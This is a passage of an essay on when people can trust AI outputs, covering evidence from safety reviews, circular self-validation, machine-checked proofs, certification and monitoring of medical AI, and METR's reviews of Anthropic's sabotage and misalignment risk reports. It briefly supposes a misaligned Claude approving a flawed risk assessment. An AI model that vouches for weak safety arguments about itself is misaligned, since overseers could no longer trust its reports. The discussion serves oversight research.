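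You can consistently accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. It matters how often the methods would indicate a low risk if the risk were high. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that the risk is low, and that the methods would indicate a low risk 95 per cent of the time if it were low and 80 per cent of the time if it were high. After a favourable result, you should be about 91 per cent sure. You would have good reason to believe the conclusion, but hardly any of it would come from the result. The program that cleared every X-ray had a more extreme form of this defect, since it gave the same answer whatever was on the film.

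The reviewers' own reason, that the models' capabilities were limited in July, will also weaken as models become more capable, so it offers little reassurance about the following year's models.

METR has reached similar verdicts before. In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its agreement relied partly on the fact that people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that AI automating research posed very little catastrophic risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that this risk was low for the models of mid-July, but considered it plausible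 that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Sources that vouch for themselves

For their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report. That limits what any reviewer can establish, because a source's outputs alone cannot establish its track record. A driver who concludes that her petrol gauge is accurate because it always agrees with itself makes the simplest form of this mistake. The philosopher William Alston called such reasoning *epistemically circular*, because it relies on a source to show that the source is reliable.

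A hospital could unknowingly test an AI system against records that the system's own flags produced. Suppose doctors check a random 40 per cent of flags with CT scans and enter the rest in patients' records as collapsed lungs. An auditor who later compares the flags with the records will conclude that 71 per cent of flags were correct, although the true figure is 28 per cent. If the vendor then retrains the system on those records, it will learn to repeat its false alarms, and its flags may match future records even more closely.

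Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. If Claude were misaligned, it might approve a bad assessment, so its approval is weak evidence that the models are safe. But if Claude pointed out a gap in the argument, people could check it for themselves, so criticism from a suspect source can still be useful.

If every source of evidence must be checked against independent evidence, the checking never ends. Doctors check flags against CT scans, which they have learned to trust partly by comparing them with what surgeons found, but the surgeons relied on their eyes. Alston argued that nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them at some point. A reliabilist can accept this, because external justification does not require anyone to prove that a process is reliable. In practice, the hospital only needs a check that could have shown that the system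 was wrong, such as a CT scan, rather than a record copied from a flag.

### Proofs that a computer can check

For some tasks, people have an independent check so good that the AI's own reliability hardly matters. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). People could accept the result without reading every line or estimating how often Claude makes mistakes.

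Let *g* be the share of an AI's proposed proofs that are correct, and *h* the chance that the checker accepts an incorrect one. If the checker accepts every correct proof, then

chance that an accepted proof is correct = *g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*) × *h*)

This is the formula for positive predictive value, with the checker in place of the X-ray system. Suppose only one proposed proof in 1,000 is correct. If the checker wrongly accepts one incorrect proof in a billion, about one accepted proof in a million is wrong. If it wrongly accepts one in 1,000, about half of the accepted proofs are wrong. So an unreliable AI is harmless only when the checker accepts incorrect proofs at a far lower rate than the AI produces correct ones.

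People still have to confirm that the formal statement at the end of the proof is the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier, but they can do this by reading the statement and its definitions, without reading the whole proof. The check also covers only what Claude wrote in Lean, not remarks it makes about prime numbers in English.

Medical tasks rarely have a check this good.

| Task | Independent check | How far users depend on the AI's reliability |
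|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | The proof checker, before anyone uses the result | Hardly at all |
| Flagging a collapsed lung | A CT scan of the flagged patient | Little for confirmed flags, but heavily for films the system clears |
| Predicting death within a year | The outcome, which comes too late for the decision | Heavily |
| Choosing between two treatments | Trials that compare groups, but nothing for the individual patient | Heavily |

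### Certifiers

A ward doctor cannot run a validation study, and a patient may not know which experts to believe. Schmidt and Blatt think computational reliabilists have overlooked the institutions that could vet systems for doctors and patients. They want certifiers to assess systems in standardised ways, under constant scrutiny from other experts. A doctor could then cite the certificate as her reason for relying on the system. Certification could also make systems more reliable, since developers would have to meet the standards.

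In their proposal, developers must give certifiers a *construction model* of the system. It lists the important design choices, including the system's main parts and how they interact, the problems the developers foresee in particular uses, and what they have done about them. For the X-ray system, it might record that most training films of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube. A certifier who read that would know to test the system on untreated patients. She would have some idea of where errors were likely to come from without having to trace how the network classified any particular film.

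Schmidt and Blatt conclude that computational reliabilists cannot entirely avoid questions of transparency. That seems right, but the transparency reliabilists need is fairly modest, and it is valuable because it helps certifiers find out how often the system is wrong.

They also suggest that certifiers use something like clinical trials, which can show that a drug works even when nobody can explain how. A trial of the X-ray system could randomly assign patients to doctors working with or without it and compare the patients' outcomes. This would test the doctors and the system together. The MASAI trial did much the same for breast screening.

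A drug made next year should contain the same compound as one made today, but a vendor may retrain an AI system several times before then. If hospitals also adjust the system to their own patients, a certifier may never see the version a particular doctor uses. A certificate should therefore name the version it covers, and someone should test the system again locally, as Wong and colleagues recommend for Epic's model.

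### Monitoring after deployment

Even a model that never changes can perform worse as patients and equipment change, so someone has to keep checking it. Hatherley describes a conventional approach, in which users report problems or auditors occasionally look for them, and a dynamic one, in which people or software monitor performance all the time. In a third, continuous approach, developers also keep updating the model with new data. That may keep it up to date, but it also means monitors have to check a model that keeps changing.

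The rate at which the system flags films is the easiest thing to monitor because it doesn't require a diagnosis, but it can be a poor guide to accuracy. The invented system normally flags 6.8 per cent of films. If a new X-ray machine reduced the system's sensitivity from 95 to 60 per cent, the system would still flag 6.1 per cent. After 5,000 films, the hospital would have only about an even chance of distinguishing this drop in the flag rate from ordinary variation, and the system would have missed about 40 collapsed lungs instead of 5.

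Counting known misses would work faster. Suppose doctors eventually discover half of all misses, for example because a later scan shows the collapse. The hospital would normally learn of one miss in every 2,000 films, but with the new machine it would learn of about eight. That should be a clear warning, provided doctors report the misses to someone who counts them.

### Trusting the certifier

Certification may seem only to move the problem, since a patient who could not judge the X-ray system now has to judge the certifier and may be no better at that. Schmidt and Blatt answer that people in liberal democracies can usually trust certifiers, because free speech allows others to expose misconduct. They think such trust would probably be unreasonable without that scrutiny.

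Public scrutiny is harder when the evidence is secret. In October 2026 Anthropic announced it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators would see this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally.

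METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of this arrangement. The company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the evidence behind them was missing. Readers therefore know they are relying on METR's judgement but cannot check it.

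Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is not really independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges doubts that an accountant with similar ties could properly audit a client. The point about authority is hard to dispute, since Anthropic can dismiss METR in a way that it could not dismiss a regulator. But METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's reports, and Anthropic did not redact the October review of the misalignment section, although it had the right to. This is some evidence of independence, but METR had agreed in that review that the risk was low. A harder test would be if METR concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model.

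A reliabilist can treat a certifier as another source whose reliability people should measure. A regulator could submit systems with known faults, much as a hospital plants known errors among a supervisor's cases, and count how many faults the certifier finds. It could also compare certified error rates with the rates that hospitals later observe. X-ray systems make enough mistakes to build up such a record within a few years. There is no such record for catastrophes that have never happened, so a certifier of that risk has to persuade people by its arguments and its success in finding lesser faults.
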